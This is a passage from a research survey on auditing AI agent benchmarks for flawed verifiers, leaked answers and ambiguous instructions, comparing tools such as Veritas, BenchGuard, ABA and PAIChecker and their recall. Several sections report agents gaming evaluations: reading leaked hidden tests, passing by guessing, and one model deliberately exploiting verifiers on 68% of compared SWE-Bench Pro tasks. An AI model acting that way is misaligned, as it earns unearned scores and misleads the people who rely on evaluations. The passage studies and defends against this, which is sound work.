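The easiest checks are to run the reference solution, which must pass, and to submit an attempt that does nothing, which must fail. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran both on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They needed reliable official verifiers to compare with their system, Veritas, which writes verifiers automatically. In 24 of the tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing also leaves it in the right state.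 In 23 of these, the verifier checks only the database, so it gives full marks to an agent that does nothing.

A reference solution may fail because of a fault in the auditor's own set-up. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution failed on 22 of 66 tasks, ten more tasks produced no verdict, and one environment didn't build. Zhang and colleagues excluded these 33 tasks without calling them defective.

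Repeating a check also helps. In MCP-Atlas, a language model marks the answers to all 500 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues had it mark the same answers twice, its verdict changed on 72 tasks.

These checks miss many flaws, including the hidden order in the email task and most wrong reference answers. They also miss a weak test if it rejects an empty answer, and neither run shows which files an agent can open.

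### Near misses and harmless variations

To test verifiers more thoroughly, Zhang and colleagues altered the reference solutions to create near misses and equivalents. Near misses leave out a step or change a value slightly and should fail, while equivalents add something harmless, such as an extra database lookup, and should still pass. For the email task, a near miss could be a file without Mia's address, which the test correctly rejects, and an equivalent could be a file in a different order, which the test wrongly rejects.

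In 33 τ²-bench tasks, the verifier rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near miss. It rejected only 53% of near misses on average in these tasks. In 36 of 106 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written tests, the reference patch still got full marks after one block of changes was removed.

No τ²-bench task rejected an equivalent solution, but this is weak evidence that the verifiers accept all correct work, because an extra lookup barely changes a solution. Similarly, the email task's reference solution would still pass if it displayed `contacts.txt` before sorting it. Exposing that task's hidden order requirement takes a solution with a different order, which someone has to think of trying.

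Simple alterations to a correct patch can also fail to expose weak tests. Zhang and colleagues deleted one added line from the reference patches of 131 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the tests reliably rejected nearly all the results. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) instead had Claude Sonnet 4 write incorrect patches that were meant to pass, and at least one passed on 14 of 49 tasks from the same benchmark.

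### Proposed tests that reject the reference solution

Rajan then tried to repair 11 tasks by having a language model write tests that would reject the incorrect patches. A model judge read the proposed tests and predicted that they would work for ten of the 11 tasks.

Rajan sampled eight of the judge's 24 approvals and ran the tests. One test worked, six failed on the reference patch, and one couldn't run because of how the existing test file was organized. For example, a test for Django's `escape()` function checked that it turned HTML codes into ordinary characters, but the function does the reverse. The judge had assessed what the tests would check if they worked and did not detect that they were broken.

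Rajan therefore added a step that runs every proposed test on the reference patch before the judge sees it. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) failed. The system then requested replacements, and nine of the 11 tasks got tests that passed this step and satisfied the judge. Without replacements, only three would have. The run with the extra step cost $3.60, compared with $5.57 for the run without it.

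This step catches only tests that reject the reference solution. If a proposed test for the email task required alphabetical order, it would pass.

### Refuting a finding, then running it

Running a task can also confirm flaws suspected from a static audit. Zhang and colleagues audited 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, which range from survival analysis to option pricing. A language-model agent, the auditor, read each verifier's source code and reported suspected flaws. A second agent, the refuter, tried to disprove each finding, given only the finding and the source code.

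The refuter could reject a finding if the auditor had misread the code, invented numbers or exaggerated the severity. It could also reject one if the faulty code could never run, if another check would catch the problem, or if the verifier's behavior was intentional. Any doubt counted as a rejection. Where possible, the team then turned a surviving finding into a concrete solution, predicted its score and ran it on the real verifier.

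| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| The auditor reported a flaw | 723 |
| The cited code existed | 715 |
| The finding survived refutation | 158 |
| The team ran a concrete solution | 70 |
| The run confirmed the flaw | 36 |

The 36 confirmed flaws affect 27 of the 82 tasks, or 33%. One verifier checks five totals in a table of transactions but not which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". Most of the confirmed flaws involve leniency like this, but one verifier gave a score of 0 to standard commands for a computing cluster.

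More than 27 tasks are probably defective. Of the 34 runs that didn't confirm a flaw, 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks, one crashed, and two contradicted the finding. If every finding that survived refutation were real, 62 tasks would be defective. The refuter may also have discarded real flaws, since 83% of its rejections were on the grounds that the behavior was intended or the severity exaggerated, and only 4% were on the grounds that the finding misread code or invented numbers.

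A run shows how a verifier behaves, but someone still has to decide whether it should behave that way. This is easy in the transaction task, but in other tasks the refuter's judgement about what the designers intended matters as much as the run.

### Failures that the task caused

Agents can expose flaws by producing solutions that the auditor didn't think of. For their failure audit of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in its developer's own agent program and in a simpler one called mini-swe-agent. For each failure, a language model read the transcript, patch, test log and tests, and decided whether the tested model or the task was at fault.

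The failure audit flagged 54 tasks, including the vuls task with `Sample.app`. The earlier file audit had flagged 161 tasks but missed 39 of these 54. Only 15 tasks appeared on both lists, so neither method could replace the other. Audits that start from failures tend to miss leaks and weak tests, because these help agents pass.

Running agents also revealed a problem with the verifier. In one task from flipt, every correct patch has to update an example configuration file, and the hidden tests change the same file. If an agent's edit differed from the tests' edit, the verifier couldn't install its tests and the attempt failed. Such conflicts caused 44 failures by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. A static reviewer could easily miss this problem, because the instruction and the tests are each reasonable and the conflict depends on what the agent writes.

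### Scanning transcripts for four kinds of flaw

A transcript can show an agent finding an answer, or trying several formats until one works. Mohl and colleagues built language-model scanners that look for four kinds of flaw:

- **Ground truth access:** the agent can find the answer, or seems to remember it.
- **Answer format ambiguity:** the instruction omits a requirement such as units, precision or output structure.
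- **Guessing vulnerability:** the agent can pass by guessing.
- **Tool failure:** missing software, a broken website or a similar fault gets in the agent's way.

The scanners grade each transcript from 0 to 3. A 0 means no evidence of a flaw, 1 means possible evidence, 2 means a clear flaw that doesn't seem to affect the evaluation's validity, and 3 means a clear flaw that affects which models pass. A grade of 2 or 3 counts as a flag.

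Real flaws were rare in the transcripts the team used to develop the scanners, so the team also created artificial flaws. They then froze the scanners' prompts and tested them on transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench, KernelBench, τ²-bench and CVE-Bench, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scanning models. People reviewed 742 test transcripts: 333 for ground truth access, 167 for tool failure, 163 for format ambiguity and 79 for guessing. The team chose a large share of flagged transcripts for review, then weighted the results to estimate performance on the whole test set.

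The results below include specificity, the share of sound transcripts that a scanner correctly leaves unflagged.

| Flaw | Scanner | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Ground truth access | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Format ambiguity | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Format ambiguity | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
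| Guessing | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Guessing | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

If 13 of 100 transcripts show real leakage, GPT-5.4, with a recall of 0.70, would catch about 9 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 14 (16%) of the 87 sound transcripts. A person would then have about 23 flagged transcripts to read, of which about 9 (39%) would show a real leak. Sonnet 4.6 would raise about 4 false alarms but catch only 5 or 6 of the 13 leaks.

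Counting a flag from either model raises recall for leakage only from 0.70 to 0.75, with a precision of 0.37. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's recall is 0.58 to 0.84.

Format ambiguity is the category closest to a specification mismatch, and each scanner found fewer than half of the cases. An agent that happens to choose the expected format leaves little sign that the instruction was unclear. In one CVE-Bench attempt, the ambiguity was visible because the agent first sent the literal word `file_path`, then reread the instruction, sent the file's actual path, and passed.

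Many false alarms came from missing information about how a benchmark was supposed to work. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged the ordinary conversation between customer and agent in τ²-bench as a leak. The scanners also flagged almost every CVE-Bench attempt for leakage, probably because hacking tasks involve looking for hidden information.

The human grades are an imperfect standard too. Reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced them, and they sometimes disagreed about what counted as a flaw. If people and scanners missed the same flaws, the true recall is lower than the recall in the table. But Mohl and colleagues did little to optimize the scanners and consider the results a lower bound on what such tools can do.

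### Telling reviewers the intended solution

According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer model receives the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, as well as the transcript. The list includes examples of what to report and what to ignore. Three models rate their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10 and cite the relevant messages, and CAISI counts cases with an average rating of at least 5. A case rated 9, 5 and 2 would therefore count, even though one model found it unconvincing.

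Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, especially on hacking puzzles, where they had often mistaken legitimate solutions for unintended ones. CAISI gives no figure for the improvement. Stating the rules more clearly in the agents' prompts also reduced false alarms.

CAISI started with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for example, every internet search or every success that differed from the intended solution. People then read the flagged transcripts and narrowed the criteria. This makes sense for rare problems, because people can discard false alarms but won't see cases the reviewers miss. Reading a few random transcripts is much less effective. If agents cheat successfully in 0.3% of attempts, CAISI's lower estimate for Cybench, a random sample of 100 transcripts has about a 74% chance of containing no cases.

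### Passes that agents didn't earn

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined only successful attempts. They collected 3,810 from five benchmarks and asked whether the agent had earned each pass.

A pattern-based tool first searches transcripts for signs of answer leakage, such as commands that read version history or contact outside websites. If the agent read version history, the tool also compares that material with the agent's submission. A language-model judge then reads every transcript, flagged or not, and treats a pass as legitimate unless it finds evidence otherwise.

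A second judge looks for reasons to overturn the first judge's verdict. If the first judge found the pass legitimate, the second looks for cheating without seeing that verdict. If the first judge found it illegitimate, the second checks whether the cited evidence is sound. When the judges disagree, a different model decides. Disagreements changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases.

Luo and colleagues separate deliberate exploitation from passes that only reveal a weak verifier. They call a pass deliberate exploitation only when evidence shows how the agent cheated, that it meant to cheat, and that the cheating was relevant to its grade. In one task, an agent was told to add tests to an existing file but put them in a new file and still passed. The agent may have made a mistake, but the verifier did not enforce a stated requirement. This distinction matters when repairing a benchmark because a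 leaked answer and a missing check require different fixes.

Two authors labeled 39 transcripts to check the system. They agreed on 31, and the system matched them on all 31. This suggests that the system handles clear cases well, but the check doesn't measure its accuracy on the eight where the two authors disagreed.

### Files alone or files with transcripts

In ABA's transcript mode, the auditor also reads test results and the agent's finished work. When a transcript shows a failure, the auditor has to decide whether the agent was at fault. If the solution is incomplete, the auditor must check whether the instruction asked for the missing parts or only the tests required them.

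Wang and colleagues compared ABA's static and transcript modes on eight benchmarks. With transcripts, the share of tasks with a major issue rose by 8.5 percentage points on average, while the share whose worst issue was minor fell by 2.4 points. People checked 25 major issues that the transcript mode reported on SWE-bench Verified and fully confirmed 92% of them.

Each mode found flaws that the other tended to miss. Only the transcript mode found contamination during a run and changes in the environment since the author built the task. Ambiguous metadata and leaks through the test files showed up mainly in the static audit. This is a little surprising, since the transcript mode can also read the task's files. Perhaps the auditor reads them less carefully when it also has a long transcript to explain.

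On average, the static audit caught 53% of the major issues that the transcript mode reported. Wang and colleagues take this as support for static audits, but reading the files alone still missed almost half of those issues. Some of the difference between the modes could be random variation between runs, and running each mode twice would show how much.

### Questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass

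An auditor can find suspect questions without reading them, by comparing many models' results. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarizing a model's ability with its average score. If the average really captures everything about ability that the answers reveal, then the chance that a model with ability θ passes a question with difficulty z is

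P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(z − θ))

The Rasch model, which psychologists use to analyze exams, assumes that the chance of passing each question rises with ability. It also assumes that, among AI models of equal ability, passing one question is unrelated to passing another. Any correlation between two questions must then come from differences in ability, and it shouldn't be negative because ability helps with both. A question that stronger models tend to fail is therefore suspect.

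Suppose six models score 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 on the other tasks in a benchmark. On the email task, the three best models keep the addresses in their original order and fail, while the other three use `sort -u` and pass. The correlation between passing the email task and the score on the other tasks is about −0.88. This gives a reviewer reason to inspect the email task, although it doesn't show which order the task requires.

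Truong and colleagues use three signals to flag invalid questions: a question's average correlation with every other question, a measure of whether those associations exceed chance, and its correlation with the total score. They tested the signals on 997 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which earlier reviewers had found 88 invalid questions. The signals beat two simpler statistical methods, but no single signal found all 88. Experts also examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed up to 84% as invalid.

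The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, although someone first has to run many models. A language model can then review each question alongside a few models' answers. Stanford AI Lab reports that OpenAI's o1 identified invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K with 98% precision. Most of the problems were grading errors, such as accepting "4" but not "$4.00".

The method can fail when a benchmark tests several skills. A sound question about a rare skill may correlate negatively with the rest if models that have this skill are worse at everything else. The method also needs some models to pass and others to fail. The original vuls task gave no signal because every set-up failed it. The method can also miss leaks, because stronger agents may be better at finding them, which would make the correlation positive.

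Results across models can also suggest whether known flaws affect scores. Rajan compared how 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified performed on 14 tasks whose tests had accepted an incorrect patch and 35 tasks whose tests hadn't. Among tasks that people rated as similarly difficult, pass rates were 14 percentage points higher on those whose tests had accepted an incorrect patch. However, all 14 of those tasks come from two projects, Astropy and Django, so part of the gap may reflect those projects. The large number of submissions doesn't solve this problem, because they all attempted the same tasks.

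### Flaws that no agent meets

A transcript can reveal only the flaws that the agent encountered. If every agent ran `sort -u` on the email task, even a hundred transcripts could fail to reveal the hidden ordering requirement or the leftover folder.

Agents often don't use a leak that is available to them. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues had removed the fix from the version history, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container. The agent read it in only one of seven new attempts. If the chance of finding the copy is one in seven per attempt, an agent would miss it in three straight attempts about 63% of the time.

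The choice of agent also affects what an auditor can find in the transcripts. Luo and colleagues found deliberate exploitation by GPT-5.6 Sol on 68% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks they compared, but none by GPT-6 Astra. Network and history access may have differed between the runs, so Astra may not have had the same opportunities. Still, an auditor with only Astra's transcripts would have seen no examples of Sol's exploits.

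Mohl and colleagues also found that their scanners flagged more transcripts when agents tried to get around the task, and they suggest using agents that deliberately look for shortcuts. Such an agent would probably open the leftover folder in the email task, but it could miss the hidden order because it would pass by copying the saved output. To expose that flaw, an auditor needs an agent that solves the task honestly and makes a different choice from the author's.

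## How many known flaws the reviewers find

Measuring recall requires a count of all the real flaws in a benchmark, and nobody has such a count for a benchmark of any size. SWE-bench Verified has been scrutinized more than most, but its audits produced very different totals. OpenAI found material flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks it examined. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) read all 500 tasks and found 68 in which the bug report and the human fix didn't match. ABA, the auditing tool from Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, reported a problem in 57 of the 500 from the files alone and rated only 21 of those as major. Each audit defined flaws differently, so the same reviewer could have high recall against one audit's list and low recall against another's.

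The people who wrote the tasks are usually best placed to list all the flaws in them, but they may have overlooked the flaws an auditor is looking for. Outside reviewers seldom read every task. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had engineers annotate only the 286 tasks that its filter had flagged, so its count leaves out any flaws in the other 445. Running the tasks doesn't give a complete count either. Zhang and colleagues confirmed by execution that 27 of 82 verifiers in Agents' Last Exam were defective, but those runs can't show how many flaws nobody suspected.

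### Substitutes for a complete list

Researchers therefore measure recall against a shorter list of flaws that they have some other reason to believe in. They have used four kinds of list:

| Source of the list | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' revisions | 24 issues in BIXBench | The experts worked independently of the tool | Experts miss flaws and make some needless changes |
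| Maintainers' fixes | 21 issues in Terminal-Bench 2 | Someone thought each flaw worth repairing | Maintainers keep finding more |
| The tool's own findings, confirmed by the benchmark's authors | 12 flaws in ScienceAgentBench | The flaws are real | The list omits whatever the tool can't find |
| Flaws planted on purpose | Altered tasks for testing transcript scanners | The researcher knows the total | Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones |

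A list of known flaws can quickly go out of date, as Terminal-Bench 2's did. ABA's developers measured recall using a fix the benchmark's maintainers had proposed, which covered 22 tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* describes a fuller audit by the maintainers that found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. A reviewer's recall on the longer list could be higher or lower, depending on how easy the additional flaws are to spot.

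Planted flaws avoid this problem but have others. To develop their transcript scanners, Mohl and colleagues altered tasks so that the agent could read the reference solution. The agents often ignored it, worked honestly and sometimes failed, so their transcripts held little evidence of the leak. The scanners almost always caught cases in which the researchers had told the agent to reveal its access, but agents in real runs rarely reveal it. Mohl and colleagues used the planted flaws only for development and left them out of their performance figures. Planting works better for a static audit, because a reviewer can find a saved output in the environment folder regardless of what an agent does.

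### What counts as finding a flaw

Recall also depends on how closely a finding has to match the entry on the list. Suppose the list has one entry for the email task, that the test requires alphabetical order and the instruction doesn't mention it. Three reviewers each report one finding:

- "The test accepts only sorted output, but the instruction doesn't ask for sorting." This names the actual defect, so it is an exact match.
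- "The instruction doesn't describe the output format precisely enough." This is a partial match, because it identifies the right area but not the defect.
- "The path to `contacts.txt` may be wrong." This has nothing to do with the entry.

Only the first reviewer found the flaw under strict matching, while the first two did under partial matching. If any flag on a flawed task counts, all three did, including the one whose advice would lead the author to change a correct path. Root-cause matching is similarly strict because it credits only reviewers that identify the actual defect.

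Researchers usually have a language model match findings to known issues, because reading hundreds of pairs is tedious. Tu and colleagues told their matching model to choose "partial" when it was unsure between a partial match and none, so their partial figures tend to be high. They later had two other models repeat the matching on 247 pairs from BIXBench. The original model found exact matches for 20 issues, while the other two found them for 19 and 17. The number of issues with at least a partial match stayed at 23 or 24. The team also checked every exact match behind the count of 20 by hand and found no mistakes, so the other two models may have been too strict.

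### BenchGuard and the BIXBench revisions

BIXBench gives the best independent test of BenchGuard. Experts had reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised the question, the answer or both in 17. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues that someone could fix separately, then counted how many BenchGuard found from the files alone:

| Model | Exact matches | Exact or partial | Findings on all 50 tasks |
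|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 (54.2%) | 19 (79.2%) | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 (50.0%) | 21 (87.5%) | 102 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 (45.8%) | 23 (95.8%) | 114 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 (37.5%) | 14 (58.3%) | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 (33.3%) | 14 (58.3%) | 58 |
| Any of the five | 20 (83.3%) | 23 (95.8%) | 383 |

Opus 4.6, the best single model, found about half of the 24 known issues. With so few issues, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 72%, and Opus's lead over Sonnet 4.6 could easily be chance. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of recall requires about 100 confirmed flaws. If one item in ten is flawed, someone would have to examine about 1,000 items to find that many.

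A reviewer can raise its partial recall by reporting more findings. Gemini 3.0 Flash made more than two findings per task and got at least partial credit for 23 of the 24 issues, but it identified fewer than half of them exactly. A task author who received a vague finding about the right part of a task would still have to work out what was wrong.

Using all five models raised exact recall to 83.3% when a match from any one model was enough. Recall fell to 62.5% when two models had to match an issue exactly, and to 45.8% when three did, which is worse than Opus 4.6 alone. All five models entirely missed one issue, an ambiguous "frequency ratio" that the experts redefined as the proportion of a particular strain.

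Individual results on this list are also unstable. Tu and colleagues repeated the audit with short summaries of what an agent had done on each task. Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 11 exact matches to 16, while Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that much of the difference is noise, though the summaries may have helped one model and distracted the other. The union of all five models' matches rose only from 20 to 21.

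### Circular evidence from ScienceAgentBench

BenchGuard's figures on ScienceAgentBench look better. Opus 4.6 exactly matched 10 of the 12 known flaws (83.3%), and the five models together matched 11. But the list came from Tu's own auditing, so a flaw that BenchGuard can't detect was unlikely to be on it, and the result can't show how many such flaws there are.

The numbers are still useful as a test of consistency. Each of the other four models exactly matched only seven of the 12 flaws, although a BenchGuard audit had already shown that a language model could find them all. Someone who ran one of those models once would have missed the other five.

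ABA, using Opus 4.6, also matched 10 of the 12 flaws exactly. This is slightly stronger evidence because a different tool produced the list, but the list is still biased toward flaws that language models tend to notice.

### ABA and the Terminal-Bench fixes

ABA with Opus 4.6 matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues exactly (62.5%) and 19 at least partially (79.2%). ABA's other main test uses the maintainers' fix to Terminal-Bench 2, which they wrote without seeing ABA's findings. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence because the maintainers were repairing a benchmark that people use rather than preparing a test for an auditor.

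Of the 22 repaired tasks, they set aside four whose repairs concerned computing resources or the reference solution, and split the other 18 repairs into 21 issues. ABA exactly matched 14 issues (66.7%) and at least partially matched 17 (81.0%). The 95% interval for the exact-match rate is about 45% to 83%. ABA also had transcripts of agents attempting these tasks, so the result isn't directly comparable with BenchGuard's audit of files alone.

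Leaving out the four tasks may overstate ABA's recall. If each had one issue and ABA missed them all, its exact recall would be 14 of 25, or 56%. The maintainers' list also omits some flaws. ABA flagged 11 tasks outside the fix, and the team checked 11 findings on seven of these tasks and fully confirmed eight of the findings.

The total numbers of tasks flagged by different audits give a rough upper limit on recall, even without matching individual findings. ABA's static audit, with the newer Opus 4.7, flagged 57 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If all 57 were among the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed, ABA would have found 70% of OpenAI's list, or 26% counting only its major issues. On SWE-Bench Pro, ABA flagged 227 tasks, and Dan's team later repaired or removed 480, so ABA can have flagged at most 47% of those. This is a harsh standard for a reviewer that only reads the files, because more than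 half of the 480 had faults in the grading scripts or container, and some repairs addressed very mild omissions.

The essay *every benchmark is broken* describes a test-coverage audit of Terminal-Bench 2 with Claude Opus 4.5. The audit found 13 tasks with real or possible problems. Even if all 13 are among the 28 tasks that the maintainers eventually found defective, the audit caught only 46% of the defective tasks. The model was asked only about coverage, so some of the tasks it missed had defects it wasn't asked to look for.

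### Naming the defect in Task Verification Bench

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (2026) builds a larger test from the same kind of evidence. Its Task Verification Bench collects defects that benchmark authors acknowledged when they released updated versions of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. An agent gets a task's original files and has to find the defect. It gets credit only for identifying the root cause, because a vague warning isn't enough to fix the task.

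GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, found 35% to 60% of the defects across SWE-bench and two parts of Terminal-Bench. Counting any flag on a defective task as a detection, even if it gave the wrong reason, would have overstated the detection rate by up to 54 percentage points. At that size, a reviewer could appear to catch nine in ten flawed tasks while correctly explaining fewer than four in ten. The overstatement matters most where flawed tasks are common, because a reviewer that flags almost every task will flag nearly all of the flawed ones.

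The 35% to 60% range is close to the exact-match results on BIXBench, although the tasks are very different. This similarity makes explanations specific to one benchmark, such as a peculiarity of bioinformatics questions, less likely.

When GPT-5.4 had access to the test harness and could run the tests on its own code, it unexpectedly tended to attribute failures to that code rather than to the benchmark. On the email task, a reviewer making this error would write the addresses in their original order, fail the test, and conclude that it should have sorted them. Gemini mostly avoided the error, and the choice of model mattered more than the design of the reviewing process. Auditors who let a reviewer run the tests should therefore check that doing so doesn't make its reviews worse.

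### A benchmark with every task labeled

Wang, Xu and He avoided short lists of known flaws by labeling two whole benchmarks. Two annotators independently examined all 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym and all 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual. Both benchmarks pair bug reports with human fixes, as SWE-bench does. The annotators agreed closely on which tasks were flawed (Cohen's kappa of 0.91), and a third person settled their disagreements. They found a mismatch between report and fix in 44.3% of SWE-Gym tasks and 24.3% of SWE-bench Multilingual tasks.

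Their tool, PAIChecker, has three agents look for different kinds of mismatch. A coordinator then drops labels with weak evidence, and another agent checks the remaining labels against the code. The table compares its recall with that of a single prompt to the same model:

| Model | SWE-Gym, PAIChecker | SWE-Gym, one prompt | Multilingual, PAIChecker | Multilingual, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
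| GPT-5.3 Codex | 91.2% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 54.7% | 91.8% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% | 79.8% | 74.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 62.7% | 53.1% | 54.8% | 42.5% |

SWE-Gym has 1,080 flawed tasks, so chance explains very little of these differences. But a recall of 91% here doesn't mean that PAIChecker is nearly twice as good as BenchGuard. These figures count a flawed task as found even if the tool reports the wrong kind of mismatch. PAIChecker also reads material outside the task, including the discussion of the bug and later changes to the project. If a maintainer had to repair the original fix a month later, that repair nearly proves the fix was defective. PAIChecker also used the same set of categories as the annotators, so it checked for the same kinds of flaws they did.

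The categories cover more than specification mismatches, including, for example, tasks in which an earlier change had already fixed part of the bug.

PAIChecker's list of flawed tasks has little in common with that of another tool, SPICE, which applies the criteria that human reviewers used for SWE-bench Verified. Of the 644 tasks that both tools checked, SPICE flagged 143, PAIChecker flagged 281, and both flagged 78. If the tools had flagged tasks independently at those rates, about 62 would have overlapped. Much of the disagreement comes from their different definitions of a flaw. For example, PAIChecker flagged one task because its reference fix introduced a new bug, which SPICE did not flag.

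### The Berkeley catalog of 50 issues

The Berkeley pipeline has the highest published detection rate, 100% on 50 known issues. Its developers collected the issues from public reports and papers about Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench and KernelBench. They then improved the language-model detector and the formal detector until the pipeline caught all 50.

This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but it doesn't measure recall. Whenever a detector misses an issue on a known list, its developers can add a rule or instruction that covers it, and with enough rounds they will reach 100% on any list. The result doesn't show whether the detectors would catch issues that nobody had used to improve them.

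A fair test would have held back some issues until the detectors were final, as Mohl and colleagues did when they froze their scanners before testing them. If the pipeline had found all 50 issues on the first attempt, its recall on similar issues would be at least 94% with 95% confidence, because a detector with lower recall would find all 50 less than 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the detectors were tuned on the same issues, so the figure doesn't establish any lower limit on recall.

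### Mismatches and leaks separately

The BIXBench results apply only to specification mismatches, because none of the 24 issues is a leak. Of these issues, 21 are missing requirements and three are errors in the reference solution. Tu and colleagues don't report recall separately for missing requirements, but Opus 4.6 matched 13 issues, at most three of which were reference errors. It therefore found between 10 and 13 of the 21 missing requirements, or 48% to 62%.

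ScienceAgentBench allows a finer breakdown, with the same caution about its origin. When the models could also read an agent's program for each task, they exactly matched the following share of flaws, counting each of the five models' attempts at each flaw:

| Part of the task at fault | Known flaws | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 7 | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Reference solution | 4 | 13 of 20 (65%) |
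| Evaluation script | 1 | 5 of 5 |

The flaw in the evaluation script is a conflict between SMILES strings and drug names, which a reader can see by comparing two lines. Only Opus 4.6 identified a case of contaminated test data, a flaw that Tu and colleagues classify as an error in the reference solution.

The PAIChecker paper reports an F1 score for each kind of mismatch, which combines recall and precision, so recall alone isn't available. On SWE-Gym, the tool with GPT-5.3 Codex scored 84.2 out of 100 at detecting tests that demand exact wording missing from the bug report. The same model with a single prompt scored 4.9. PAIChecker defines this flaw by three conditions: the test contains a fixed value, the fix introduces that value, and the report doesn't mention it. A model evidently does much better when it checks three concrete conditions than when it has to recognize the problem from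 a general description.

The evaluations of BenchGuard, ABA and the Berkeley pipeline don't report recall separately for leakage. The coverage audit of Terminal-Bench 2 did find the leaked files in `fix-git`, but one success isn't enough to estimate recall. The figures of 70% and 42% for Mohl's two scanning models concern leaks visible in transcripts, so they don't measure the recall of a reviewer that reads an environment folder. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* concludes that models can already save reviewers work on defects in a task's text, but that checking the infrastructure still takes human expertise.

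### Newer models

Stronger models than those tested are now available. BenchGuard's results come from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ABA's recall figures come from Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 now top the ranking on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a set of demanding programming tasks. Models that are better at understanding a large program should also be better at noticing that its tests contradict its description.

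One later measurement gives some support to this. Aggarwal and Hu's reviewer, which uses GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, found 81% of its known flaws. But it looks for only one kind of mismatch and was tested on a different list of flaws, so the newer models may not fully explain the result. Running them on the 24 BIXBench issues would give a more direct comparison, though still an imperfect one, because those revisions are now public and a recent model may have seen them in training.

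### How many clean transcripts are enough

If a reviewer finds nothing, the benchmark may be sound or the reviewer may have missed the flaws. Knowing the reviewer's recall lets us calculate how much confidence to place in a clean result. Mohl and colleagues do this for transcripts, setting 5% as the highest acceptable share with flaws.

Suppose that 5% of transcripts show a flaw and that the reviewer catches a share *s* of them. The chance that a randomly chosen transcript both shows a flaw and gets a flag is 0.05 × *s*. The chance that *n* transcripts produce no flag is therefore (1 − 0.05 × *s*)ⁿ. To rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05, which gives

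n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.05 × s)

With a 5% limit, a perfect reviewer would need 59 clean transcripts, one with 80% recall would need 74, and one with 50% recall would need 119. With a 1% limit, the reviewer with 80% recall would need 373.

The recall in this formula is uncertain. GPT-5.4's recall for leakage has a 95% interval of 58% to 84%, so an auditor using it could need anywhere from 70 to 102 clean transcripts. A cautious auditor would use 102.

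The calculation also assumes that a person checks every flag, so that false alarms don't count as flaws. It assumes that the transcripts are independent, too. Five attempts at each of 24 tasks make 120 transcripts, but an ambiguous instruction that affects one attempt will probably affect the other four, so the auditor learns much less than from 120 different tasks. A low rate of flawed transcripts also doesn't guarantee a low rate of flawed tasks, because agents don't run into every flaw.

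In a static audit that covers every task, a reviewer with recall *s* misses all of *k* flaws with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ. At the 54.2% recall of BenchGuard's best model, the chance of missing four flaws is about 4%, so a report that finds no flaws would be good evidence that a benchmark has fewer than four. That holds only if the reviewer misses flaws independently. If all four flaws are leaked files and the reviewer never opens the environment folder, it will miss all four.

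## False alarms, human judgement and repair

High recall is not much use if most findings are wrong. Someone has to check each finding and decide whether to repair the task, discard it or leave it alone. This review usually takes much longer than the audit. BenchGuard's five models took less than 12 minutes to audit 50 tasks, while the engineers who checked the flags on SWE-Bench Pro took about two hours per flagged task.

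### Checking 200 flagged tasks

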